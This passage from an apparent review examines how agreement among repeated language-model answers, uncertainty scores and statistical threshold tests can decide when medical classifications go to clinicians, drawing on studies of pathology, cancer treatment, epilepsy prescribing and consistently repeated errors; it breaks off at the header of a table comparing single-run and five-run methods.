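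A common category can also make unanimous votes look more useful than they are. In *AR-Med* (2025), a study of medical search results, language models cast six votes on how relevant each result was. When all six agreed, their label differed from the human one in only 1.16% of cases, compared with 7.56% overall. But about 97.8% of the unanimous items belonged to the most common category, "highly relevant". Giving all of them that label would have produced a disagreement rate of 2.19%, so most of the apparent reliability came from how common that category was among them.

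### Two runs on patient feedback

Loi, Morquin and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency in Large Language Models Ensures Reliable Patient Feedback Classification*, had GPT-4 code 100 comments that patients had written after staying at a French university hospital. Each comment could mention any of 21 subjects, such as meals or medical care, in a positive or negative tone. The system kept a code only if two independent runs of the model both produced it.

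The researchers also tested a check on the model's reasoning. For each code, GPT-4 had to quote the comment and connect the quotation to the category through a link from a list that human experts had approved. The system dropped codes without a valid link. In the table, recall is the share of true codes that the system kept, and the last column is calculated from precision and recall.

| Rule for keeping a code | Precision | Recall | Wrong codes kept per 100 true codes in the comments |
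|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 72% | 87% | 34 |
| Two runs agree | 84% | 82% | 16 |
| Reasoning check alone | 72% | 81% | 32 |
| Agreement and reasoning check | 87% | 75% | 11 |
| Human experts, for comparison | 87% | 64% | 10 |

Requiring two runs to agree removed about 18 wrong codes and five right ones. Adding the reasoning check removed four or five more wrong codes but also seven right ones, a much worse ratio. However, the check also removed every code that the researchers classed as a hallucination. These made up 16% of the codes from one run and 4% of those that two runs agreed on, so some hallucinations recurred across runs and needed a different kind of test.

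Loi and colleagues discarded codes that only one of the two runs produced, so their system had no deferral. If it had sent those codes to a reviewer, the reviewer would have checked about 46 codes for every 100 true ones, and around ten of the 46 would have been right. A perfect reviewer would therefore have raised recall from 82% to about 92% while keeping the number of wrong codes at 16. Deferral would suit a hospital that wants to find every complaint about safety, but discarding may be good enough for counting common complaints.

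The reference labels probably make the recall figures too high. A fourth expert judged a list of codes that the three human experts and GPT-4 had proposed. A subject that none of them proposed was not on the list, so missing it did not count as an error. The experts had also chosen comments rich in information, and results may differ on ordinary comments.

### Ten samples on pathology reports

Cancer staging is closer to the classification tasks in earlier sections, because each report has one correct category. In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, Chang, Lucas and colleagues (2024) tested Med42-70B, a medical model derived from Llama 2, on breast cancer pathology reports from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection. The model assigned a T stage, which describes the tumour's size, to 1,031 reports and an N stage, which describes spread to the lymph nodes, to 800. Each task had four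 categories, and the stages recorded in the collection served as reference labels.

Prompting the model to reason in writing before answering raised the average F1 score across the T categories from 0.688 to 0.790. Adding a vote over ten samples raised it only to 0.793 and left the N-stage score unchanged at 0.825, even though the samples often disagreed.

Chang and colleagues then gave each report with a split vote back to the same model, together with the arguments for every stage it had proposed, and took ten new samples. The F1 scores rose to 0.800 for T stage and 0.838 for N stage, while average answer entropy fell by 78% and 75%. The model had become far more consistent but only slightly more accurate, so agreement in the second round would be a misleading basis for accepting a label. A clinic that copied this method should use first-round disagreement to choose cases for review, or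 measure the accuracy of second-round votes separately.

The second round also skipped every unanimous report, including those on which all ten samples were wrong. Like deferral, it selected cases by disagreement, but the model reviewed them instead of a clinician. The study therefore doesn't show how accurate a model and clinician would be together in a clinic. A natural next test would be to send the same split reports to a pathologist.

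### Consistency as evidence about cancer treatment

In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) studied the much harder task of matching lung cancer patients to treatments under US guidelines. Thirteen oncologists supplied reference labels for 121 cases, spending an average of 46.5 minutes on each. The patient notes averaged about 55,000 characters, and the labels included 48 different treatments. The researchers tested six models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. The models chose the oncologists' treatment in only 11% to 36% of cases.

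Unell and colleagues had each model answer every case ten times. They measured how often the ten samples repeated the same treatment or the same path through the guidelines, and how many other models chose the same path. They then trained a simpler classifier on 70% of the data to predict from these measures whether a recommendation was right, and tested it on the rest. Its AUROC averaged 0.80, and agreement between models was the strongest predictor.

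The average somewhat overstates the method's performance because it includes Llama 3.3 70B, which had the highest AUROC (0.98) but was right in only 11% of cases. The researchers warn that errors are artificially easy to identify in such a weak model. Leaving it out would lower a simple average over the eight configurations to about 0.78. For DeepSeek-R1, consistency had little relation to accuracy. The second classifier's AUROC was 0.58 when it used only that model's own answers.

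Even if the scores ranked answers well, clinicians would still have to handle most of these cases. Suppose a model is right 35% of the time and the second classifier has an AUROC of 0.80, with scores for right and wrong answers following two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that rejects nine in ten wrong answers would then accept about 23% of cases, and only 71% of the accepted treatments would be right. The researchers describe the scores as calibrated, but the AUROC does not measure calibration. The test portion contained only about 36 patients, so any threshold is uncertain.

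Comparing different models by their consistency can be misleading too. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* tested several models four times on each of 107 cases of liver, pancreas or bile-duct cancer. Gemini 3 Pro changed its first recommendation least often, in 12.8% of later answers, and matched the care team's decision in 67.3% of cases. GPT-4o changed its first recommendation in 30.2% of later answers but matched the team in 72.9% of cases. That difference of six cases may be due to chance, but the results don't support choosing a model for its consistency alone.

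### Epilepsy prescribing with several prompts

In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested deferral on doctors' notes about children with epilepsy in Uganda. The task was to predict which drug combination the treating doctor would prescribe. Cohort A had 332 patients, and cohort B, used only for testing, had 367. The main experiments covered each patient's first three visits.

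Their system compared its suggestions for 50 patients in cohort A with the doctors' prescriptions and revised its prompt after each batch. The researchers kept the five prompts that did best on another 20 patients, ran each of them on every new visit, and combined the suggestions into a confidence score. The score therefore measured agreement among different prompts for one model. This is similar to vote share, except that the suggestions vary because of differences in the prompts as well as sampling.

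| Visits accepted | Cohort A: coverage | Cohort A: correct | Cohort B: coverage | Cohort B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence at least 0.95 | 14% | 97% | 18% | 99% |
| Confidence at least 0.90 | 33% | 94% | 40% | 96% |
| Confidence at least 0.85 | 56% | 86% | 56% | 92% |
| All visits | 100% | 70% | 100% | 75% |

"Correct" means that the system's first choice exactly matched the drugs the doctor prescribed. A majority vote over the prompts was correct in 66% of visits in cohort A and 73% in cohort B, and the weighted combination added four points in A and two in B. Accepting only the half of visits where the system was more confident, and deferring the rest, raised accuracy much more, to 90% in cohort A and 95% in cohort B. On the deferred visits, the system's first choice would have been correct about 50% of the time in A and 55% in B, which leaves plenty of room for a specialist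 to do better.

The confidence scores need recalibration before a clinic can treat them as probabilities. Under the paper's formula, a drug combination ranked first under all five prompts scores 0.85. It can score higher only if the three suggestions from a prompt include it more than once. The figures for cohort A imply that accuracy was only about 75% for visits scoring between 0.85 and 0.90.

High confidence may also mostly select visits with simple prescriptions. At the first visit in cohort A, one of the system's three suggestions matched the doctor's prescription for 90% of patients who received a single drug and 31% of those who received a combination. The accepted visits could therefore be mostly ones that frontline doctors already handle well. The doctor's prescription also may not be the best treatment, because it may reflect which drugs were available or affordable. Rajesh and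 colleagues acknowledge this and plan to predict seizure control directly.

### Scores from a single answer

Some systems decide whether to defer without running the model again. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that sorted orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. It used a smaller language model, trained for the task, that gave a probability for each category. The system accepted a label only if its probability was high enough, the symptoms in the note fitted the category and there was no warning about the language.

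On 5,000 held-out records, this rule accepted 72.3% of the classifier's labels, and 84.4% of those matched the diagnostic labels in the researchers' hospital-based collection. Accepting every label gave 71.5% accuracy. The classifier was right on about 38% of the records that the rule deferred to clinicians. If clinicians were right on 90% of those records, the accuracy of the whole system would be about 86%. Compared with accepting every label, the rule reduced the number of wrong labels that bypassed a clinician by about 60%.

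Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, had a language model check each of 100 MRI reports for three kinds of narrowing at six levels of the lower spine. This gave 1,800 yes-or-no items, about 95% of them negative. They compared the probability the model gave in its answer with one from a small separate classifier trained on the model's internal activity while it wrote. The system deferred the items whose probability was closest to 0.5.

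Strong and colleagues measured accuracy on the remaining items as they deferred a growing share of the test set. Averaged over all deferral rates, accuracy was 99.7% with the probability from internal activity and 98.8% with the stated probability, both from a 13-billion-parameter model they had tuned for the task. A system that answered "no" to everything would average about 95%. The 540 test items were equivalent to only 30 reports and would have contained around 27 positive findings, so missing a few of these could change the results considerably.

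The system also gave the human reviewer short arguments for and against the finding, which the researchers call guided deferral. In a pilot, 20 biomedical researchers without spinal expertise judged the 30 most uncertain items. All of them became more accurate after seeing this guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. However, the guidance appeared only when a participant disagreed with the model, so participants were not prompted to reconsider when both made the same mistake.

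### Measuring calibration for rare findings

The spinal reports also revealed a weakness in expected calibration error. Strong and colleagues grouped items into bins by the probability that the finding was present. Most items fell into the lowest bin because most findings were absent. Expected calibration error usually weights each bin by its number of items, so good calibration in the lowest bin can hide large errors at higher probabilities, where most decisions about a rare finding take place.

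Their alternative, the imbalanced expected calibration error, gives part of the weight equally to all bins. If bin m contains nₘ of the n items and there are M bins, its weight is

(1 − γ) × nₘ/n + γ/M.

The formula gives the ordinary measure when γ = 0 and weights every bin equally when γ = 1. Strong and colleagues used ten bins and a γ of 0.3, so even a nearly empty bin received at least 3% of the weight.

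Suppose 950 of 1,000 items fall in the lowest bin, where the average probability differs from the observed rate by 0.01. The other 50 are spread over the remaining nine bins, each with a gap of 0.30. The ordinary error is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 0.02. With a γ of 0.3, the lowest bin's weight falls from 0.95 to 0.695 and the other bins' total rises from 0.05 to 0.305, which gives an error of about 0.10. The researchers found a similar rise, from 0.01 to 0.08, for probabilities taken from the tuned model's internal activity.

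The same measure would work with repeated samples, using the fraction of votes for the rare category as the probability. Bins with very few items have more influence on this measure, so the result can vary a lot between small test sets. The choice of γ is also partly arbitrary. Rare findings that the model confidently misses have little effect on the result because they fall in the crowded lowest bin, so a clinic still needs to count missed cases in each category.

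### Choosing thresholds and checking labels

The epilepsy results show a trade-off between coverage and accuracy, but Rajesh and colleagues selected their thresholds on the same visits they used to report that trade-off. They say a clinic would have to fix its threshold in advance and monitor it. *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* followed a sounder procedure with older classifiers for cancer pathology reports. The researchers raised the threshold in steps of 0.001 on one set of reports until accuracy reached 97%, then applied that threshold unchanged to a separate test set.

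A separate set also lets researchers take into account how serious each kind of error is. *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy* used 287 of its 1,433 images to choose one threshold for "malignant" and another for "benign". The penalty was 2 points for a missed tumour, 1 for a false alarm and 0.15 for a deferral. If the probabilities were accurate and the reviewer made no mistakes, these penalties would mean accepting "benign" only when the probability of a tumour is below 7.5%, and "malignant" only when it is above 85%. Clinicians might reasonably set a much higher penalty for a missed tumour, which would send more apparently benign images for review.

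Many clinical test sets are too small to support separate thresholds. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* ran GPT-5.4 Thinking three times on each of 30 cases and used the majority recommendation for its main analysis. With 30 cases, the 95% margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 18 percentage points. Dividing them by vote pattern and then by category would leave few cases in each group.

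Reference labels are also uncertain, especially when a model helped to make them. In Zhou and Li's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed the first labels, and two researchers who were not clinicians revised 38% of them. This could favour Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models they tested, and reinforce mistakes that several models share. Unell and colleagues banned their oncologists from using AI and checked compliance with screenshots. Even so, the oncologists initially agreed on only 7 of the 11 cases that received two independent reviews.

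In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels in a Large-Scale Chest CT* (2026), radiologists reviewed samples of cases in which GPT-5.4 disagreed with a dataset's existing labels, with equal numbers from each direction of disagreement. They also labelled 100 randomly chosen reports for all 18 abnormalities, which gave 1,800 labels to compare with those from the dataset, individual models and a majority vote across models. A clinic testing deferral could likewise have clinicians label a random sample of accepted cases as well as the deferred ones, because reviewing only disagreements would miss any error on which every source agreed.

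## Wrong answers on which all samples agree

A threshold on agreement cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. This is the main objection to using agreement to decide which cases to defer. In the worked example with 1,000 cases, nearly all the errors left among unanimous votes were such repeated errors.

### How often unanimous answers are wrong

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang and colleagues measured wrong answers on which all samples agreed, using Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The model answered each question eight times at a temperature of 0.7 and gave its reasons each time. MMLU-Pro medicine is the medical part of a general question set.

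| Question set | All eight answers agree | Wrong among these | Unanimous and wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% | 8% |
| MMLU-Pro medicine | 59% | 17.7% | 10% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% | 12% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% | 23% |

On MedQA, 100 of the 746 unanimous answers (13%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, whose specialist questions are far too hard for this model, four in five unanimous answers were wrong. The error rate of unanimous answers on easy questions is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on hard ones. The rate may also vary by specialty. In emergency medicine, 11 of 42 unanimous MedQA answers were wrong (26%, 95% interval 15% to 41%).

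Better models can have fewer such errors. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model of the same size tuned for medical reasoning, was wrong on 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers. But size alone may not help. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. It defined an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all matched it. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so repeated sampling missed a larger share of their errors.

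Semantic entropy distinguished correct answers from errors that varied across samples with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, sometimes well below chance. These errors have almost no entropy by definition, while some correct answers vary a little and so look less certain than the errors.

Dangerous errors can also be consistent across samples. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could plausibly cause serious harm or delay. Confidence, calculated from normalised entropy over repeated samples, averaged 0.95 for correct answers and 0.88 for these high-risk errors. The models made high-risk errors on 12.0% of questions, and about two thirds of those errors had a confidence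 of at least 0.80. In a separate test of eight models, majority voting reduced high-risk errors only from 9.4% to 9.1%.

### Why a model repeats an error

Researchers have not established how much each possible cause contributes to these errors. Tan and colleagues suggest that the errors may come from misconceptions common in the training data or from biases introduced by later training, and they call for controlled experiments.

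A model can also miss the same detail in every sample when a case fits a familiar pattern. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a patient who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke develops fever, a cough with pus and a new lung infection. All eight samples gave the cause as *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. The correct answer was *Staphylococcus aureus*, and the clue was the week in hospital, which none of the eight explanations accounted for.

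Training may make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 people for a graduate computer science course. On difficult four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of tests, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those tests. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but the model was about as accurate. Ding notes that training on human feedback can concentrate a model's probability on one answer, but did not test whether this was the cause. Shuffling the options showed that some of the agreement came from their position in the list. A clinic could run the same test by reordering the triage categories in its prompt.

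Other stable errors come from the input. In Zhou and Li's study, missing details and cautious prompt rules probably contributed to shared errors. Drawing more samples does not address any of these causes, but a new prompt might correct a bad instruction, a second model might not share the first one's misconception, and asking the patient a question might supply the missing fact.

### Testing a unanimous answer with counter-evidence

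Wang and colleagues developed two checks for unanimous votes. The first compares the reasons given for the eight answers. A program extracts the concluding claim from each explanation, and a small language model estimates the probability that each claim implies each of the others. For every pair, the program keeps the lower probability, so a pair with 0.9 in one direction and 0.4 in the other scores 0.4. It then averages the scores of all 28 pairs. A low average means the samples reached the same answer for reasons that do not support one another.

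The researchers expected explanations to stay the same across samples when an answer came from knowledge and to vary when it came from a misconception. The results support this only weakly, as the score separated right from wrong unanimous answers with an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on MMLU-Pro medicine. This may be because a misconception can also produce consistent explanations, as in the pneumonia case, where all eight relied on the same wrong assumption.

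In the second check, the model writes two to four search queries meant to find evidence against the shared answer, and a search system returns up to eight medical documents. The model then answers the question eight more times with these documents in the prompt. It is instructed to re-examine the original answer but to change it only if the evidence warrants this. The keep rate is the fraction of new answers that match the original. In the pneumonia case, the queries were about hospital-acquired infections, and the model changed its answer to *Staphylococcus aureus* all eight times.

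Across MedQA, MMLU-Pro medicine and MedMCQA, the majority answer changed for 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous votes and 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. The keep rate had an AUROC of 0.642 on MedQA, 0.638 on MMLU-Pro medicine and 0.729 on MedMCQA, compared with 0.5 for vote share. Combining the keep rate with the check on reasons raised the AUROC to 0.685 on MedQA and 0.688 on MMLU-Pro medicine. Adding the probability the model had assigned to its own text raised the MedQA figure to 0.730.

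Most wrong answers stayed the same after the challenge, including 86% of those on MedQA. If a clinic deferred only the answers that changed, it would send about 41 of the 746 unanimous MedQA answers to a clinician, of which 14 would be wrong and 27 right. The error rate among the rest would fall only from 13.4% to 12.2%. Accepting the new answers instead would be worse, because the clinic would lose 27 correct answers and gain at most 14.

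Ranking the unanimous cases by the combined score and deferring the lowest ones would do more. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.685. Deferring the lowest fifth would then catch about 39% of the errors and reduce the error rate to about 10%.

To find out what made the model change its answers, the researchers repeated the MedQA test with parts of the procedure removed or replaced:

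| Instruction | Documents in the prompt | Wrong answers changed | Correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge the answer | Counter-evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Challenge the answer | None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Challenge the answer | Unrelated | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | Counter-evidence | 12.0% | 3.6% |

The content of the documents therefore caused nearly all the changes, and asking this model to reconsider without new evidence did not help. Other models may change their answers more readily. Llama 3.1 8B changed 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers but also up to 28.3% of its correct ones, so a clinic would need to set the cutoff for the keep rate separately for each model.

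The check took a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of the 72 seconds needed for the original answers. It applies only to unanimous votes, so cases that the clinic already defers take no extra time. The evidence comes from three small models and multiple-choice questions. For triage, the system would need to search clinical guidelines, and a literature search cannot reveal what a patient left out of a message.

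Evidence can also lead a model's samples to agree on a wrong answer. When the first eight answers differed, Wang and colleagues' system retrieved documents and ran up to seven more rounds, with a prompt that encouraged the answers to converge. Over all MedQA questions, agreement in the final round had an AUROC of 0.512, compared with 0.677 for the first round. A clinic should therefore base deferral on the first vote, both here and in Chang and colleagues' work on pathology reports, which also used a second round.

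Wind and colleagues found a similar risk when they gave models evidence before the first answer. A single search of a radiology reference site cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 9.6% of questions. A search in several steps gave higher accuracy but more high-risk errors (10.3%), and average confidence in those errors rose from 0.88 to 0.93. Short explanations by clinicians cut high-risk errors to 2.6%, but the clinicians had written them knowing the correct answers.

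### Changing the prompt

Rewording the prompt can show that a label depends on the instructions as well as the patient. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, had GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano read hospital discharge summaries and choose the main reason for admission from 47 categories. One prompt was in ordinary prose, one asked for supporting quotations first, and one was a questionnaire. The temperature was 0, so repeating a single prompt would have revealed little of the variation in labels.

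With GPT-5.4, switching prompts changed the main category on about 12% of notes. Given these pairwise figures, a clinic that deferred every note on which the three prompts disagreed would review between 12% and 17% of notes. With the smaller model, it would review 32% to 44%. Switching between the two models while keeping the same prompt changed the category on 46% to 48% of notes, so if a clinic required both models to agree, little more than half of notes would be classified without review.

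Murin measured how often the outputs differed but, without reference labels, could not measure how often they were wrong. Many differences came from the categories the models had to choose between. The models also filled in 17 fields with "yes", "no" or "not documented", and 69% of the disagreements between prompts were between "no" and "not documented". A clinic that doesn't need that distinction can merge the two values before counting disagreements. It would then have fewer cases to review and would still count every disagreement about whether a finding is present.

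Many stable errors also persist when the prompt is reworded. The people who collected Ding's data wrote their own prompts, and an average of two to three people tested each question. For 28% of the science questions, everyone who tested GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement among samples, yet at most 30% of the samples were correct.

### Using other models

A second model can expose a self-consistent error only if it doesn't make the same one. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between the self-consistent errors of two models from different companies. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

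Studies of multiple-choice questions suggest much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that models that failed a question in its 2026 legal benchmark chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

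These percentages have different denominators. The 9.6% is a share of all the first model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the second model answers correctly. The 60% and 87% cover only questions on which the models being compared were wrong. Errors can also differ in more ways when answers are free text, so a triage task with four categories is closer to the multiple-choice studies.

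Wind and colleagues tested four committees of three models. Without added evidence, all three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions on average, and the majority vote was wrong on 17%. A rule that accepted only unanimous labels would therefore have let through about a third of the committees' errors. On each of the 15 most dangerous questions, more than half of the 34 models also made a high-risk error.

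Disagreement between models is more useful for deferral than for choosing a label. In the Colombian law study, a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. On about 14% of questions, the vote was wrong but at least one model was right. A reviewer who saw the dissenting answer could correct some of these errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a way to choose committee members that combines models from different families, but notes that no voting rule can produce the right answer when every member is wrong.

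A second model can also check an answer without writing its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how unlikely the first model's answer was according to a second model. If the second model assigns probability pₜ to token t of an answer with T tokens, the score is

exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ).

For a single-token label, the score is 1/p, where p is the probability the second model gives the label. A label with a probability of 0.8 scores 1.25, while one with a probability of 0.05 scores 20 and would go to a clinician. On a general multiple-choice set, the score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. The method requires a second model that can return probabilities for text it did not write.

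Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal activity of both models. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.93, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 using the first model alone. The classifier needs labelled training cases and access to the models' internals, which commercial services do not normally provide.

### Asking for missing information

When every sample lacks the same fact, the direct remedy is to obtain it. In the simulated deployments covered in the next section, a model repeated some misdiagnoses because imaging was missing. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested whether models could recognise and fill such gaps. It presented each of 50 synthetic patients four times, with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of their findings revealed, for a total of 200 cases. The model could diagnose, ask for one more finding or defer to a clinician, and was not told how much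 was missing. If it asked, it chose a question from a list, received the answer from the patient's record, and then had to diagnose or defer.

At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases. In the cases that already included all the information, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more half of the time, while Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis 92% of the time.

Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same cases, allowing it only to diagnose or abstain. The counts below follow from their reported rates.

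| Result in 200 cases | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The option to ask reduced coverage from 69% to 54% and selective accuracy from 77% to 72%. It prevented 14 of the 32 original errors, but the totals imply that 13 of those cases went to a clinician and only one ended in a correct diagnosis. New errors in other cases nearly offset the 14 prevented.

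Qwen was also not clearly good at choosing which finding to request. In 105 cases, the researchers compared its choice with a finding picked at random from the same list. Qwen made a diagnosis in 68% of cases after its own choice and 57% after the random one, but about two thirds of the diagnoses were correct either way. The additional information seems to have made Qwen more likely to make a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more reliable.

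The study used synthetic patients, allowed only one question and made these comparisons for only one model, so it does not show that asking questions is useless. Instead of leaving the choice to the model, a clinic could require certain facts for each common complaint, such as how long a symptom has lasted, and ask the patient for any that are missing before it accepts a label.

### Consistency and known medical mistakes

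*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports a link between greater consistency and more mistakes, as might be expected if stable errors are common. However, it measured consistency by having a model produce something and then judge its own work, rather than by sampling the same question repeatedly. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new version. In another, it writes an incomplete justification for a correct answer, then judges whether the justification is complete.

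The researchers compared this agreement between a model's generating and judging roles with how often the model reproduced mistakes from a physician-validated collection. They tested ten models and found that those with higher agreement reproduced more of the mistakes, after adjusting for accuracy on MedQA. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, an increase of 0.1 was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake (p = 0.036).

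The link held only between models. Within a single model, greater agreement on a medical concept did not predict more mistakes about it (p = 0.66). The comparison between models is observational and covers only ten models, so some other difference between them could explain the link. Much of the link also depended on the test with incomplete justifications. A model that approves its own incomplete reasoning may also omit a warning sign from triage advice, which is one of the mistakes in the collection. The study gives a reason not to select models for approving their own work, but it provides no evidence that a given model's unanimous votes are less reliable than its split ones.

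## Simulated deployments, error guarantees and computing cost

A threshold on agreement cannot remove errors that a model repeats every time, but a hospital can measure how many of these errors would pass the threshold. To do this, it needs local cases with known labels and a maximum error rate set in advance. Researchers have tested such procedures by simulating them on past cases and benchmark questions. All the results in this section come from such simulations, so none of them affected patient care.

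### Testing a threshold before use

The hospital first fixes the rule, such as accepting a label only if all five samples agree, and applies it to its threshold-setting set. It then counts the accepted labels and how many of them are wrong. If the counts do not give strong evidence that selective error is below the limit, clinicians keep handling every case.

A low observed error rate is not enough. Suppose the limit is 10% and 2 of 60 accepted labels are wrong, an observed rate of 3.3%. The exact binomial test gives the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were 10%:

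0.9⁶⁰ + 60 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵⁹ + 1,770 × 0.1² × 0.9⁵⁸ = 0.0018 + 0.0120 + 0.0393 = 0.053.

The three terms are the probabilities of no errors, one error and two errors, and 1,770 is the number of ways to choose two cases from 60. The usual standard is a total of at most 5%, so the rule narrowly fails. With two errors among 61 accepted labels, the total would be 4.9% and the rule would pass. But the hospital has to set the number of cases beforehand, because adding cases until the test passes makes passing by chance more likely.

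The next table gives the smallest number of accepted cases that passes the test at the 5% level.

| Wrong labels among those accepted | Limit of 10% | Limit of 5% | Limit of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 149 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 236 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 313 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 386 |

These are accepted cases only, so a hospital whose rule accepts half of its cases has to label about twice as many. A strict error limit for a single category requires especially many labeled cases. In the triage example with unequal costs, the clinic could accept "not an emergency" only if that label was wrong less than 2% of the time. To show this, it would need at least 149 accepted "not an emergency" labels with no missed emergencies.

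### Choosing among several thresholds

A hospital that tries many thresholds on the same cases and keeps the best one is more likely to pick one that passed by luck. Learn-then-Test, a procedure developed by Angelopoulos and colleagues, corrects for this by testing each threshold against a stricter standard that depends on the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the allowed 5% chance of wrongly passing a threshold by that number. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at 0.25%. For a 5% error limit, this raises the number of error-free cases needed from 59 to 117. The hospital can then use the passing threshold with the highest coverage, with at most a 5% probability that its true selective error exceeds the limit.

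Conformal abstention (Yadkori and colleagues, 2024) also turns agreement among sampled answers into a rule with a guarantee, but it bounds a different rate, the average share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. Declined questions don't count as errors. If 4% of all cases receive a wrong accepted label and coverage is 40%, selective error is 10%. A hospital that mistook the 4% for selective error would expect 4 errors per 100 accepted labels instead of 10.

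Wang and colleagues applied Learn-then-Test to their medical examination questions. They set separate thresholds for questions with a unanimous first vote and for those on which the samples agreed only after further rounds, and declined to answer the rest. For the unanimous questions, the score combined the counter-evidence check with the check on the model's reasons. They chose thresholds on half of the MedQA questions and tested them on the other half, repeating this with 50 random splits.

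With an error limit of 15%, the system accepted 55% of the unanimous answers on average, and 9.0% of those were wrong. The accepted answers covered about 32% of all MedQA questions. Selective error stayed within the limit in all 50 splits. A simpler method, which set its threshold directly from the local scores without a test, had an error of 15.7% against a target of 10%.

The 15% limit is weak, however. Only 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong, so accepting all of them would also have met it. The system declined 45% of them partly because it had too few labelled questions to show that the error rate was within the limit. Adding more unanimous questions from the same source raised coverage to 89%. The larger set also supported a 10% limit for the first time, but for only 22% of the unanimous answers.

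Separate thresholds were necessary in this experiment. When Wang and colleagues calibrated all MedQA questions together, no threshold passed at any error limit up to 20%. Combining the unanimous questions from MedQA with those from another question set also gave no usable threshold, because the two sets had different error rates. The guarantee applies to the unanimous group as a whole, so the error rate in one specialty can still exceed the limit.

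All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same population as the labelled ones, so a test on last winter's messages doesn't cover a summer clinic with different patients. Choosing a different statistical method doesn't remove this assumption.

### One run, five runs or full deferral

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a complete procedure of this kind on 1,605 cases in four cohorts. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough to run on a hospital's own computer, so patient data stay on site. In three cohorts, the model questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests whose results came from the case record, and submitted a diagnosis after at most ten rounds. In the fourth, it read the records of liver cancer patients and named the type of cancer.

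The researchers compared two ways of ranking cases. One, five-run consistency, repeats the whole consultation five times and measures how similar the diagnoses are. The diagnoses are free text, so the software groups similar wordings to find the most common diagnosis. If no two diagnoses match, it sends the case to a clinician.

The other score needs only one run. The model rereads the evidence it has collected, without seeing its earlier reasoning or diagnosis, and rates on a five-level scale whether the evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis. The software reads the probability of each level and corrects for the model's tendency to favour certain levels regardless of content. It then multiplies the corrected probabilities by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 respectively and adds the results. If the corrected probabilities are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, the evidence score is about 0.79.

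The table shows what happened when each method accepted the half of the cases it ranked highest.

| Cohort | Cases | One run, all cases correct | Top half by evidence score | Top half by five-run consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
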